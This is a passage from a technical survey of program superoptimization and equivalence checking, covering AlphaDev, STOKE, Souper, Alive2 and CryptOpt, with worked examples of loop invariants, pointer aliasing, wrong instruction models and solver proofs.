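Mankowitz and colleagues also applied AlphaDev to VarInt, the way Google's Protocol Buffers format stores integers in a variable number of bytes. Each byte holds seven bits of the number, with the lowest seven first, and its top bit is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 becomes 10101100 00000010. To decode it, a program removes the top bit from each byte, which leaves 44 and 2, and computes 44 + 2 × 128 = 300.

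AlphaDev's decoder has 27 instructions instead of 31, has no branches, and ran about three times faster than the human version on single values. One of its tricks is to test and clear the top bit with a single subtraction. Subtracting 128 from the first byte, 172, gives 44. If the top bit had been 0, the result would have been negative, so the sign of the result shows whether another byte follows.

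The decoder does arithmetic on its input, so the argument about orderings doesn't apply. There are 2^40 possible strings of five bytes, or about 1.1 trillion, although not all are valid encodings. Mankowitz and colleagues tested the decoder on 80 inputs that cover common uses. A decoder that got those 80 right but failed on another input would have earned the same correctness reward. AlphaDev's published decoder may well be correct, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the sorting routines.

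Checking all 2^40 strings looks feasible. It would take about 30 hours at 10 million tests a second, the top speed reported for the later version of STOKE. That is far too slow for computing a reward but acceptable for a final check. A solver should also be able to do the full check, since decoding needs only shifts, masks and additions. Mankowitz and colleagues report only the 80 tests.

Some code has no reference output to match. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) describes a new hashing routine for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. A hash function turns a key, such as a user's name, into a number that a program uses to find the associated data. A new hash function can return different numbers from the old one, as long as it rarely gives two keys the same number. Tests can estimate how often that happens, but an equivalence check would reject almost any new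 hash function.

### AlphaDev against random search

To find out whether learning helped, Mankowitz and colleagues built a random search for sorting programs, based on STOKE. It used the same instructions and correctness tests as AlphaDev, and at least as much computing power and time. The search minimized program length, and the researchers timed its correct programs afterwards. Like STOKE, it did not time every edited program.

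The random search never found AlphaDev's shortest routines for three, four or five numbers when it started from an empty program. When it started from a nearly optimal sorting network, it found programs as short as AlphaDev's in all three cases and needed less computing. This fits Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp's analysis, since most of the improvement consists of deleting a few instructions from a known network.

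For lists of varying length, the random search found no correct routine when it started from an empty program. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it found correct routines, but they were slower than AlphaDev's. In this comparison, AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs, and the random search explored up to 31 trillion. AlphaDev's search was much more selective, but these counts exaggerate the difference in computation because AlphaDev runs a neural network to choose each instruction.

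### Enumeration on a notebook

Ullrich and Hack used enumeration, the method of the earliest superoptimizers, and added knowledge about sorting. Their program runs each partial candidate on every order of n different numbers and records the resulting register contents. If two candidates of the same length leave the same contents, it continues with only one of them. It also drops any candidate that has overwritten the last copy of a number, since no later instruction can restore it.

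The same results show how much sorting remains. For three numbers, the search starts with six orders and must reduce them to one. A comparator on the last two positions turns both 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3, which leaves three orders. The search tries candidates with few remaining orders first. In its fastest setting, it discards any candidate that has more orders left than the best candidate one instruction shorter.

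| Numbers to sort | AlphaDev | Random search from a good network | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 min | 0.4 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 30 min | 0.6 s | 2.4 s |
| 5 | about 1,050 min | about 345 min | 11 min |

The enumeration ran on an ordinary notebook, while the other times come from Mankowitz and colleagues' experiments on Google's specialized AI chips. The enumeration was about 95 times faster than AlphaDev for five numbers, and the ratio was larger for three and four. But the fastest setting can miss solutions. It found 222 of the 5,602 shortest programs for three numbers.

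With safer settings, enumeration can also prove that no shorter program exists, which neither AlphaDev nor random search can do. Ullrich and Hack count only the instructions between loading the numbers into registers and storing them back in memory. By this count, the shortest program for three numbers has 11 instructions. Adding three loads and three stores brings the total to 17, the same as AlphaDev's. For four numbers, a two-week search found no program with 19 instructions, so the minimum is 20, or 28 with loads and stores. The standard network already achieves this minimum.

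Leaving out ties doesn't weaken these lower bounds, because a program that sorts every input must also sort inputs whose numbers are all different, and no shorter program did that. The figure of 5,602 could be too high, though, if some of those programs mishandle ties.

The bounds also assume that the sorted numbers end up in the registers where the unsorted ones started. This may matter for five numbers. Ullrich and Hack give the optimal length as about 33 instructions, or 43 with loads and stores, but AlphaDev's routine has 42.

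### Shorter programs with other instructions

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives two programs of fewer than 17 instructions that sort three numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues had stated that no such program exists, based on a three-day search through roughly 10^32 programs. One of Neri's programs has 14 instructions and saves space by using a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes three comparisons, combines the results into a number from −4 to 3, and looks that number up in a small table that gives each input's place in the sorted order.

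Both results can be correct because they concern different sets of instructions. Ullrich and Hack confirmed the minimum of 17 instructions for programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional copies, and they presume that Mankowitz and colleagues searched the same set. Neri's programs also use jumps, or additions and subtractions that include the carry flag. With vector instructions that compute a minimum or maximum directly, Ullrich and Hack needed 8 instructions between loading and storing, instead of 11.

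Neri's 15-instruction program incorrectly sorts inputs that mix negative and non-negative numbers. It uses the carry flag, which records an unsigned comparison, so −1 counts as the largest 32-bit number and the program turns −1, 0, 1 into 0, 1, −1. A set of 13 tests, one per ordering, would not detect this if it used only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, which the program sorts correctly in every arrangement, with or without ties. One test per ordering is enough only if the program's comparisons use the same order as the specification.

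Neri also wrote a plain C version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine, but it ran 6 to 29% faster in his tests.

### Whether the search needed to learn

Learning turned out to be unnecessary for sorting a small, fixed number of values. Enumeration finds programs for three and four numbers that are as short as AlphaDev's, and a solver can remove redundant copies from sorting networks far larger than any AlphaDev attempted.

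But both alternatives came after AlphaDev and benefited from it. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp studied AlphaDev's programs to work out which copies to look for. Ullrich and Hack designed their search specifically for sorting, and the general-purpose methods they tried did much worse. One SMT solver, one constraint solver and three planning programs found a routine for three numbers, but none found one for four. STOKE failed to find a correct program for three numbers from scratch, and did not reach the shortest one when it started from a working program.

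The case for learning is stronger for routines with branches, where a program's length predicts its speed poorly and AlphaDev beat a random search that started from a good program. Ullrich and Hack's method covers only branchless code, so their results don't show whether enumeration could match AlphaDev on routines with branches.

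## When the solver cannot decide: loops, memory and hard arithmetic

An equivalence check can prove that a candidate matches the reference, produce a counterexample, or stop without an answer. Checks that rely on a solver often stop without an answer, because the solver runs out of time or memory or because the code contains something the check can't describe. AlphaDev's sorting tests always gave an answer because they consisted of a few hundred short runs, which always finish.

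If the solver proves that the two programs are equivalent, a developer can install the candidate, provided the proof's assumptions hold wherever the code will run. If the solver finds a counterexample, the developer should run both programs on that input, because a solver that uses a simplified description of the code may report an input on which the real programs agree. If their results differ, the candidate is wrong and the input becomes a new test.

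If the solver gives no answer, the reference stays in place. The developer can then give the solver more time or try an easier question, with fewer loop passes, an extra assumption or a smaller piece of code. A "yes" to the easier question is a weaker result, and the developer must decide whether it is enough.

### Why loops are different

A solver can in principle always decide whether two loop-free programs that work on a fixed number of bits are equivalent, because they have finitely many inputs, but it may take too long. Loops cause a more basic problem because STOKE's original validator wrote one constraint for each instruction, and the number of instructions a loop executes can depend on an input.

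Loops make program equivalence undecidable. For any program P, we can construct a reference and a candidate that each take a number n as input. The reference always returns 0. The candidate runs P for n steps and returns 1 if P has finished by then, and 0 otherwise. The two are equivalent exactly when P never finishes, so a procedure that could decide equivalence for every such pair could also decide whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

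The argument assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in theory go through them all, but one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

### Checking a fixed number of passes

Bounded checking replaces each loop with k copies of its body and compares the resulting loop-free programs. According to *Unbounded Software Model Checking with Incremental SAT-Solving* (2018), the bound k makes the question decidable but is also the method's main limitation.

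Suppose the reference fills an array of 32-bit numbers with multiples of 3:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)  a[i] = 3 * i;
```

The candidate replaces the multiplication with a running total, a common compiler optimization:

```
t = 0;
for (j = 0; j < n; j++) { a[j] = t;  t = t + 3; }
```

This is correct if t has 32 bits. If t has only 8 bits, it goes wrong when the total passes 255:

| Pass | Reference writes | Candidate with 8-bit t writes |
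|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 189 | 189 |
| 86 | 255 | 255 |
| 87 | 258 | 2 |

A check with a bound of 86 passes finds no difference, and raising the bound to 87 finds the counterexample n = 87. Raising the bound doesn't solve the problem in general, since a 16-bit t would be right for 21,846 passes and wrong on the next.

A bounded proof is enough if the loop can never run more than k times. Otherwise, the candidate needs a guard that runs the reference program whenever the loop would take more than k iterations. This loses the speedup on long loops, where it would usually save the most time.

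### Alive2: bounded checking for LLVM

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) applies bounded checking to LLVM IR. It takes a function before and after an optimization and checks whether the new version refines the old one. Its formula represents each register as a value plus a poison flag, and each pointer as a memory block number plus an offset within that block. Function arguments may also be poison or undef.

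Alive2 splits the refinement question into smaller queries. One looks for an input on which only the new function has undefined behaviour, another for an input on which only the new function returns poison, and others for differences in ordinary results or in memory. Smaller queries are easier for the solver, and the query that fails shows the developer what went wrong.

Alive2 copies a loop's body up to the chosen bound, sends any further iteration to a dead-end block, and excludes every input that would reach that block. This prevents false alarms when the two versions have different numbers of iterations, but it also leaves longer runs unchecked.

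Lopes and colleagues recommend at least two copies of the loop, and sometimes as many as 64. LLVM may combine 32 passes of a loop into one pass that uses vector instructions, so 64 copies of the old loop cover only two passes of the new one. But on LLVM's own tests, Alive2 could prove fewer functions correct as the number of copies rose, because more checks ran out of time or memory.

Those tests include about 36,000 functions that test LLVM IR optimizations. Alive2 found 121 failures, of which 15 came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, who had fixed 28 by publication, some with patches from the Alive2 team.

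In one bug, LLVM reordered additions so that it could do two at once. It replaced ((a + b) + c) + d with (a + c) + (b + d), where the numbers were 8-bit and the additions carried the "no signed wrap" flag. With a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, the original sums are 0, 100 and 0, so nothing overflows. The new version starts with 100 + 100 = 200, which exceeds the limit of 127 and produces poison. The fix was to drop the flag. The two partial sums then wrap around to −56 and 56, which add up to the correct 0.

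To find out what Alive2 misses, Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 randomly chosen LLVM bugs that other people had reported. It detected 29. One of the missed bugs involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 doesn't support, and another appeared only after about 65,000 passes. Alive2 missed the other five because it assumed that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, even when the function has their addresses.

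They also ran Alive2 while compiling five complete programs, with a limit of one minute and one gigabyte of memory per solver query. These are the results for pairs of functions that LLVM had changed:

| Program | Proved | Refuted | Out of time or memory | Unsupported feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 333 | 10 | 735 | 1,125 |
| gzip | 884 | 4 | 965 | 754 |
| oggenc | 440 | 4 | 660 | 663 |
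| ph7 | 1,393 | 28 | 1,372 | 2,755 |
| SQLite | 2,314 | 38 | 2,202 | 7,543 |

Alive2 proved or refuted less than a quarter of the pairs, and its proofs cover only runs within the loop bound. Raising the time limit from one minute to five did not help much, increasing proofs by less than 5% and refutations by less than 17%.

A tool with so many non-answers can still be very good at finding bugs. Lopes and colleagues wanted no false alarms, so that LLVM's developers would take every report seriously. If a counterexample depends on a feature that Alive2 only approximates, Alive2 lists the feature instead of reporting a bug. A compiler team can reasonably keep an existing optimization after a non-answer, because other evidence, such as review and years of use, supports it. A new candidate from a superoptimizer has no such record, so a non-answer should be enough to reject it.

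*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) lists the basic limits that remain in Alive2. Its solver has difficulty with large functions, it checks loops only up to a bound, and it must check each integer width separately. A result proved for 8-bit numbers may not hold for 16-bit ones. For example, "x is at most 255" is true of every unsigned 8-bit number but not of every unsigned 16-bit one.

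### Proving every pass at once

To cover every n, a checker can use induction. It needs a relation between the two programs' variables that holds at the start of every pass, called a loop invariant. For the running total with a 32-bit t, this one works:

i = j, t = 3 × i, and the two arrays hold the same numbers.

The proof has three parts:

- At the start, i, j and t are all 0, and both programs have the same array.
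- If the relation holds before a pass, both programs write the same number to the same position. Afterwards, i and j have both grown by 1, and t is 3 × i + 3, which is 3 times the new i.
- Because i = j, both loops stop at the same time, and the arrays are then equal.

For the second part, the solver looks for values that satisfy the relation before a pass but violate it afterwards. The formula contains just one pass of each loop, so it is the same size whether n is 10 or a billion. For the version with an 8-bit t, the solver finds i = 85 and t = 255, for which the next t is 2 instead of 258.

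A failed step doesn't always mean that the programs differ. Suppose the checker leaves "t = 3 × i" out of the relation and keeps the rest. The solver can then choose i = j = 0 and t = 7, so that one program writes 0 and the other writes 7. No real run reaches that state, so the step failed because the relation was too weak. The checker has to try another relation or stop without an answer.

Test runs are a good source of relations. At the start of successive passes, the values of (i, t) are (0, 0), (1, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 9), which suggests t = 3 × i. If no test used an n above 10, the data also suggest that t never exceeds 30. In *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking*, Churchill, Padon and colleagues (2019) collect many such guesses and check each one with a solver. They discard those that fail and repeat until the solver can prove all the rest. The guess "t is at most 30"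 fails because the next value can be 33, but the proof doesn't need that bound.

As with candidates, a guess can come from anywhere as long as the solver proves it. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026), which compares hardware circuits, applies the same kind of induction check to suspected relations from any source, including hints from the tool that changed the circuit. In *A Data Driven Approach for Algebraic Loop Invariants*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues guess polynomial equations from test runs. For a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to i, such an equation would be 2 × sum = i² + i.

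### Loops that run different numbers of times

In *Data-driven equivalence checking* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2013), STOKE's developers used test data to relate two loops. According to Churchill and colleagues, that method matched the passes of the two loops one to one. This works for the running total but not for vector code, where one pass may do the work of four.

In *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client*, Churchill, Sharma and colleagues (2017) added loop proofs to a superoptimizer for Native Client, a system in the Chrome browser for running untrusted machine code safely. The superoptimizer used a bounded check to guide its search and a fully sound check to accept the result. The bounded check suits the search because a failure gives it a concrete input to use, which a failed induction proof may not. Churchill and colleagues optimized 13 string functions from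 the C library, proved the new versions correct, and reported a median and average speedup of 25% over the versions Google shipped.

The 2019 method no longer needs the passes to match one to one. In its main example, the reference flips all the bits of each number in an array, one number per pass. The candidate handles two numbers per pass, after handling the first separately if the array's length is odd. For five numbers, the reference makes five passes and the candidate makes two.

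The checker pairs points in the two runs where both programs are about to work on the same address. These points come after one, three and five numbers. At each point, the arrays are equal and both programs have the same number of elements left. The solver then proves that two passes of the reference and one pass of the candidate preserve this relation. It must also rule out every other combination of branches, such as one program stopping while the other continues.

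To find a pairing, the checker tries simple equations that relate a register or stack location in one program to one in the other. It tried between 182 and 3,318 equations per benchmark. On average, about 3% gave a pairing that also fitted a separate set of tests, but every benchmark had at least eight equations that did. *Counterexample-Guided Correlation Algorithm for Translation Validation* (Gupta, Rose and Bansal, 2020) uses counterexamples to guide the choice of pairing.

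Churchill and colleagues tested their method on 28 functions from a test suite for vectorizing compilers. For each function, they compared GCC's lightly optimized code with the fully optimized code from GCC and from Clang. They proved 55 of the 56 pairs equivalent, and the check on the remaining pair timed out.

The benchmarks were a favourable selection. The researchers started with a suite of 156 functions and removed 96 that neither compiler could vectorize, which they considered easy, and 6 duplicates. They then left out 26 of the remaining 54, which had function calls, two-dimensional arrays, indirect memory access or reordered loops. They also replaced floating-point numbers with integers and assumed that different arrays don't overlap.

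The median proof took 45 hours of processor time, and the longest successful one took 1,166. At the cloud price of $0.01 per processor hour, these proofs cost $0.45 and $11.66. That is cheap for a library function that millions of programs use, but such proofs are far too slow for checking every candidate in a search.

They also checked `strlen`, which finds the length of a piece of text by looking for the zero byte at its end. The GNU C Library has a handwritten version that reads eight bytes at a time. The checker proved it equivalent to a simple loop in 3.3 minutes on one processor core. The fast version may read a few bytes past the end of the text, which could crash a program if it weren't allowed to read them. These reads are safe here because x86-64 processors control access in much larger blocks, and each eight-byte read stays within one block. But the proof doesn't show that they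 are safe, because the checker doesn't model crashes caused by forbidden reads.

The method still can't handle some simple loops. Suppose the reference adds 1 to a counter m times in an inner loop, and repeats that n times, while the candidate adds m to the counter n times. One pass of the candidate corresponds to m passes of the inner loop, and m can be any number, so no fixed pairing works. If m can take only a few known values, the checker can use a separate pairing for each. The method also can't handle a candidate that reorders an unlimited number of memory writes, such as one that fills a table by columns instead of rows. Its relations can describe two memories as equal except at a fixed number of places, but halfway through, the two tables may differ almost everywhere.

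### Pointers that may overlap

Memory can cause non-answers even without loops. Consider this reference, in which p and q are addresses:

```
*p = 1;  *q = 2;  return *p;
```

A candidate could do both writes and return 1 without reading memory again. This is correct unless the writes overlap. If p and q are the same address, the reference returns 2, and if the writes overlap only partly, it may return some other number.

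Without further information, a checker must assume that each memory operation could touch any object in use, as Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*. The number of cases grows quickly. For ten unknown addresses, there are 115,975 possibilities for which ones are equal and which differ, not counting partial overlaps.

One remedy is to guess from test runs which addresses never overlap, have the solver prove the guess, and then use a simpler formula. Churchill (2019) calls this alias relationship mining in *Blackbox equivalence checking of program optimizations*. It makes larger checks feasible without weakening the result, but it doesn't help if the addresses can overlap or the solver can't prove that they don't.

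The other remedy is to assume that the memory regions don't overlap. This assumption becomes a precondition, and the proof doesn't apply to callers that violate it. Six of the 56 vectorization benchmarks also needed the assumption that the stack was separate from the rest of the program's data. For two arrays, a guard takes little computation because it only has to test whether one array ends before the other begins. *Conditionally Correct Superoptimization* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2015) describes a superoptimizer that looks for useful preconditions and proves equivalence under them, including for loops. Its programs were often several times faster than the output of ordinary compilers.

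### Multiplication and smaller questions

Solvers often handle integer arithmetic by turning it into logic on single bits. Adding two 64-bit numbers takes a few hundred simple operations, but multiplying them means combining 4,096 one-bit products. If two programs multiply different numbers to reach the same result, the solver may have to prove a law of algebra by working through thousands of bits.

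If the running total goes up in multiples of 3, the solver only has to prove 3 × i + 3 = 3 × (i + 1), which it can treat as a few additions. If it goes up in multiples of an arbitrary 64-bit number c, the solver has to prove i × c + c = (i + 1) × c, which has a full multiplication on each side.

STOKE's validator replaced multiplication with an uninterpreted function, which makes the formula small but loses this law, so the proof fails unless someone supplies the law as an axiom.

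Uninterpreted functions work better for vector code because it usually multiplies the same pairs of numbers as the scalar code, but several pairs at a time. Churchill and colleagues used them for multiplication in all their benchmarks. They also report that the method worked on over 80% of the original floating-point versions when they treated floating-point operations the same way. The one benchmark that timed out had five multiplications and ten memory accesses in each pass through the loop, and GCC had combined four passes into one.

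Different solvers get stuck on different formulas, so Churchill and colleagues ran two solvers with two descriptions of memory and took whichever answer came first. The only drawback is the extra computing time.

Checking a smaller fragment also makes the formula easier to solve. If a multiplication feeds into the code that changed, the checker can omit it and treat its result as an unknown input, as Souper does with values it can't represent. The checker may then reject a candidate that depends on a fact about that value, for example that it is even because one factor was 2.

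Alive2 can also simplify the solver's task by checking each LLVM optimization separately instead of comparing the original function with the final one, so each check covers a relatively small change. This requires a correct program after each step, which a compiler provides but a random search like STOKE's may not.

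## How the checker itself can be wrong

A check that stops without an answer costs at most a speedup. A check that wrongly answers "equivalent" puts a faulty program into use with a proof attached, and people may then stop looking for the fault. An acceptance is only as reliable as its trusted base, which is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what it says. For a solver-based check, that is a long list:

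| Part | What has to be true | A known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program | It does what its users need | Lean ports that failed about 12% of the tests the originals passed |
| Earlier compiler stages | They haven't changed the program's meaning | LLVM stages that introduced undefined behaviour |
| Instruction model | It matches the processor | Wrong formulas for 42 instruction variants in STOKE |
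| Simplification rules | They hold for every value | "A + 0 = A", applied to floating-point numbers |
| Solver | No counterexample exists when it reports none | A wrong answer from Z3 |
| Later compiler stages | They translate the accepted code correctly | The LLVM bugs that Alive2 found |
| Processor | It follows its specification | The division error in Intel's 1994 Pentium |

### How Souper broke working programs

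Sasnauskas and colleagues traced miscompiled programs to three causes outside Souper's own code. Only one of them involved a wrong answer from the solver.

Sometimes an LLVM stage had already turned a well-defined program into one with undefined behaviour before Souper received it. The program kept working because no later stage used the undefined behaviour to optimize it. The reordered 8-bit sum that Alive2 caught, (a + c) + (b + d) with the "no signed wrap" flags still attached, is a bug of this kind. The processor's additions wrap around, so the total is still correct and tests pass.

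Suppose an earlier branch has established that a and c are both 100. Under LLVM IR's rules, a + c overflows and makes the whole sum poison, so Souper may replace the sum with any constant, such as 7. The solver's proof is valid for the code it received, but that code was no longer equivalent to what the programmer wrote.

Such bugs stayed in LLVM for years because ordinary compiler tests rarely reveal them and LLVM's developers disagreed about how to fix them. Souper's users could switch off some of the LLVM stages responsible, but switching off one of these, InstCombine, would also disable most of LLVM's own peephole rules. They could also tell Souper not to exploit undefined behaviour, but would then lose the rewrites that depend on it.

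In other cases the application itself relied on undefined behaviour, and LLVM happened to compile it as the application's programmers expected. Several SPEC 2006 integer benchmarks misbehaved after Souper optimized them, unless the researchers stopped Souper from exploiting undefined behaviour. GCC's developers warned of a similar problem in the release notes for version 4.8, because a new loop analysis might break two SPEC programs.

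Developers can look for these faults with LLVM's undefined behaviour sanitizer, which adds checks to a program and reports violations as the program runs. It can detect every kind of undefined behaviour that Souper exploits, but only in the runs that developers try. Even with Souper's safer setting, some of LLVM's tests gave wrong answers when the researchers used Souper to optimize LLVM itself. They suspected that LLVM was reading uninitialized storage.

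In one case, Sasnauskas and colleagues traced a program's misbehavior after optimization to an incorrect result from the solver, Z3, whose developers quickly fixed the bug. Souper writes its queries in a format that most solvers accept, so users can check a result with a second solver, but the researchers did not do this routinely.

They also compiled randomly generated C programs, read hundreds of rewrites by hand, and compared results with Alive, Alive2's predecessor, which has its own description of LLVM's instructions. They still warned that Souper might contain bugs.

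### Wrong descriptions of the processor

A checker for machine code needs a formula for each instruction. People have usually written these formulas from Intel's manual, which describes the instructions informally in about 3,000 pages.

*Stratified synthesis* (2016) describes a way to learn the formulas from the processor instead. The method starts with a small set of instructions whose formulas the researchers trust. To learn a new instruction, it runs the instruction on test inputs, then uses STOKE to find a sequence of trusted instructions that produces the same outputs. It finds a second such sequence and uses a solver to check whether the two always agree. If they don't, the solver produces an input on which they differ, and the method adds it to the tests. Once enough sequences agree, the method can use the new instruction to learn others.

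This method produced formulas for 1,795 instruction variants. They disagreed with existing hand-written formulas on 50 instructions, and the hand-written formula was wrong each time.

In *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture* (2019), Dasgupta, Park and colleagues extended the work to 3,155 instruction variants. They took the semantics of about 60% of the instructions from the learned formulas and wrote the rest from the manual. Then they tested each instruction's semantics on more than 7,000 inputs and compared the results with those from real Intel processors.

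They also used a solver to compare their formulas with STOKE's for about 330 variants that the learned set lacked. STOKE was wrong about 42 of these, or one in eight:

| Kind of instruction | Error in STOKE's formula | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Shift several numbers by one shared count | Used a separate count for each number | 18 |
| Add some elements and subtract others | Swapped the additions and subtractions | 12 |
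| Multiplication and others that leave flags undefined | Described those flags incorrectly | 8 |
| Convert an integer to floating point | Left the upper half of a register unchanged instead of copying it from another | 4 |

The shift error shows how a wrong formula can lead to a wrong acceptance. Suppose one vector register holds 1, 1, 1, 1, and another holds 3, 0, 0, 0 as the shift count. Under the wrong formula, the instruction shifts only the first number and produces 8, 1, 1, 1. The processor actually shifts all four numbers by 3 and produces 8, 8, 8, 8. If the reference program shifts only the first number, a checker with this formula would accept the instruction as a replacement.

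The manual itself was wrong in at least one place, so copying it more carefully would not have removed every error. For one family of vector shifts, it suggested that the result depended on the lower 100 bits of a register, while the processor used all 128. Intel acknowledged the mistake.

The manual leaves some results undefined. After the `andn` instruction, for example, a processor may change the parity flag or leave it alone. One existing model set the flag to 0 and another kept its old value. A rewrite proved correct with either model could fail on a processor that behaves differently. Dasgupta and colleagues let the flag take any value, so a proof has to hold whether it is 0 or 1.

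The learned formulas had errors too. Their developers assumed that an instruction treats data from memory the same way it treats data from a register. This is false for one instruction that moves a floating-point number, which clears the upper half of its destination when it reads from memory but leaves that half unchanged when it copies from a register.

Another error was in the rules for simplifying formulas, which included A + 0 = A. This rule fails in floating-point arithmetic when A is negative zero, because −0.0 + 0 gives positive zero. A program can detect the difference, since dividing 1 by negative zero gives −∞ instead of +∞. The rule A − A = 0 also fails when A is NaN, the value that represents an invalid result. The learned formulas treated floating-point operations as uninterpreted functions, so nobody could run them and compare the results with a processor's. Dasgupta and colleagues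 found the errors by running their own versions, which were executable.

### STOKE's printed vector program

The vector benchmark in the original STOKE paper computes a × x + y for four pairs of 32-bit integers x and y. The printed result uses `pmullw` and `paddw`, which treat a 128-bit register as eight 16-bit numbers, instead of `pmulld` and `paddd`, which treat it as four 32-bit numbers.

With a = 1, x = 65536 and y = 0, the answer should be 65536. The printed code works on the two halves of each number separately:

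| | Upper 16 bits | Lower 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 65536 | 1 | 0 |
| Product from `pmullw` | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

Adding y leaves 0. The printed code is correct when all the numbers are non-negative and a × x + y is below 65536, so a test with small numbers would not reveal the problem. With random 32-bit values, the upper half would be right only about once in 65,000 tries.

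Schkufza and colleagues drew inputs at random by default, but a driver program supplied by the user filled the arrays. If the driver used small numbers, the code could have passed all 32 tests. The validator should still have rejected it, because the validator replaced only 64-bit multiplications with uninterpreted functions, and this program has none.

One possible explanation is that the tests and the validator shared an error. In the 2013 experiments, STOKE ran its tests in an emulator, a program that imitates the processor. If the emulator and the validator both treated these instructions as 32-bit operations, every test and the proof would have given the same wrong answer.

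The error could also be a misprint. A reader commenting on *Stochastic program optimization* found the same two instructions in the 2016 version of the paper and asked whether STOKE had a bug or had fitted its code to the tests. By then STOKE ran its tests on the processor itself, which would rule out an emulator error if the researchers had generated the code again. But they may have reused the old listing, or their software may have printed the wrong names for the right instructions. The same error in both publications makes a typing slip less likely, but the published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. In any case, the printed program is wrong, and it isn't safe to copy even if a different version was proved correct.

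### Why a search finds the checker's errors

Suppose a checker would accept 1,000 programs for some task. Of these, 999 are correct and take at least five processor cycles, while one is wrong and takes four. A program picked at random from these has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. But a superoptimizer returns the fastest accepted program it finds, so it will return the wrong one whenever its search reaches that program.

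Wrong programs are often fast because they leave out necessary work. The largest speedup in Kowalewski's STOKE experiments came from code that skipped two of its three cases. It is harder to notice when a checker rejects correct code than when it accepts wrong code, because the search moves on to another candidate.

Random testing of an instruction model works well when an error affects many inputs. Liu and colleagues used it to find 11 errors in Minotaur's descriptions of vector instructions. But it is unlikely to expose the faulty rule A + 0 = A, which fails for −0.0, because a random 64-bit pattern represents −0.0 only once in about 1.8 × 10^19 tries. A search can delete an addition of zero without ever trying −0.0, since the deletion saves an instruction and passes almost any set of random tests. If the checker uses the faulty rule, it will approve the deletion.

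Undefined behaviour creates the same pressure. Sasnauskas and colleagues compare Souper to a hostile version of STACK, which warns developers about code that compilers may break because of undefined behaviour. Souper also finds such code, but breaks the program instead of printing a warning.

### Checking with a second model

Developers can reduce the risk by checking each accepted program with another solver or another instruction model. A second solver may double the checking time, and may time out where the first one succeeded. A second model takes much more human work. Dasgupta and colleagues needed eight person-months to build theirs, with a lead author who already knew the processor well. Their model still leaves out system instructions and interactions between programs running at the same time.

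They rechecked one of STOKE's best-known results, the replacement of a bit-counting loop with a single instruction. Their checker proved the two versions equivalent, but it took about 20 minutes to work through all 64 passes of the loop. A hand-written loop invariant would reduce this to about a minute.

Two models can share errors if people write both from the same manual. Using the same solver for both adds another shared weakness. Dasgupta and colleagues used Z3 to check their conversion of the learned formulas, so a bug in Z3 could have hidden a conversion error.

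Comparing the model with a processor gives more independent evidence, but only for the inputs and processors tested. In one such comparison, the model matched the hardware on 1,548 programs from GCC's test suite. Those programs used only about 30% of the model's instruction variants, and the tests covered two Intel processors and none from AMD.

### Replaying the solver's proof

If a solver reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running both programs on that input. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and the superoptimizer accepts new code based on that report. Some solvers can record the steps that led to this result so that a much simpler program can verify them.

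The proof for the shift example is short enough to follow by hand. Let L mean "x shifted right by 3 is 0", let R mean "x is less than 8", and let u mean "at least one of the upper five bits is 1". L and R are each true exactly when u is false. The solver is looking for a case where L and R differ, so it starts with these six statements:

- L or R
- not L, or not R
- L or u
- not L, or not u
- R or u
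- not R, or not u

The proof uses a single rule: from "A or p" and "B or not p", conclude "A or B".

| Step | Statements combined | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "L or R" and "not L, or not u" | R or not u |
| 2 | "R or not u" and "not R, or not u" | not u |
| 3 | "not u" and "L or u" | L |
| 4 | "not u" and "R or u" | R |
| 5 | "L" and "not L, or not R" | not R |
| 6 | "R" and "not R" | contradiction |

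The checker only has to confirm that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones, regardless of how the solver found them. A bug in the solver's search can therefore produce a rejected proof but not a false acceptance.

This takes extra time and storage, because proofs of hard formulas can have millions of steps. It also doesn't show that the six starting statements describe the program correctly. If someone encoded the unsigned comparison as a signed one, or used a wrong instruction formula, the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

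Sasnauskas and colleagues suggested that solvers that record their proofs could make it much easier to add new optimizations to compilers that have been proved correct, but they had not tried this with Souper.

### CryptOpt: random search with a proved checker

Developers can also prove the equivalence checker correct once, then use it on any number of candidates. Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues took this approach in *CryptOpt* (2023), which optimizes arithmetic for elliptic-curve cryptography. Such code works with numbers of several hundred bits, spread over multiple registers. If it loses a carry on only one input in 2^64, random tests will almost certainly miss the error, but an attacker might be able to construct that input.

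CryptOpt gets its reference programs from Fiat Cryptography, a system that turns mathematical descriptions of these operations into simple code without branches. Fiat Cryptography comes with proofs in Coq, a program for writing mathematical proofs and checking every step.

CryptOpt translates the simple code into x86-64 instructions, then randomly changes the order of the operations and the choice of instructions that carry them out. Unlike STOKE, it makes only changes that are meant to preserve the result, so it doesn't have to score wrong programs. It also times the candidates on the processor during the search.

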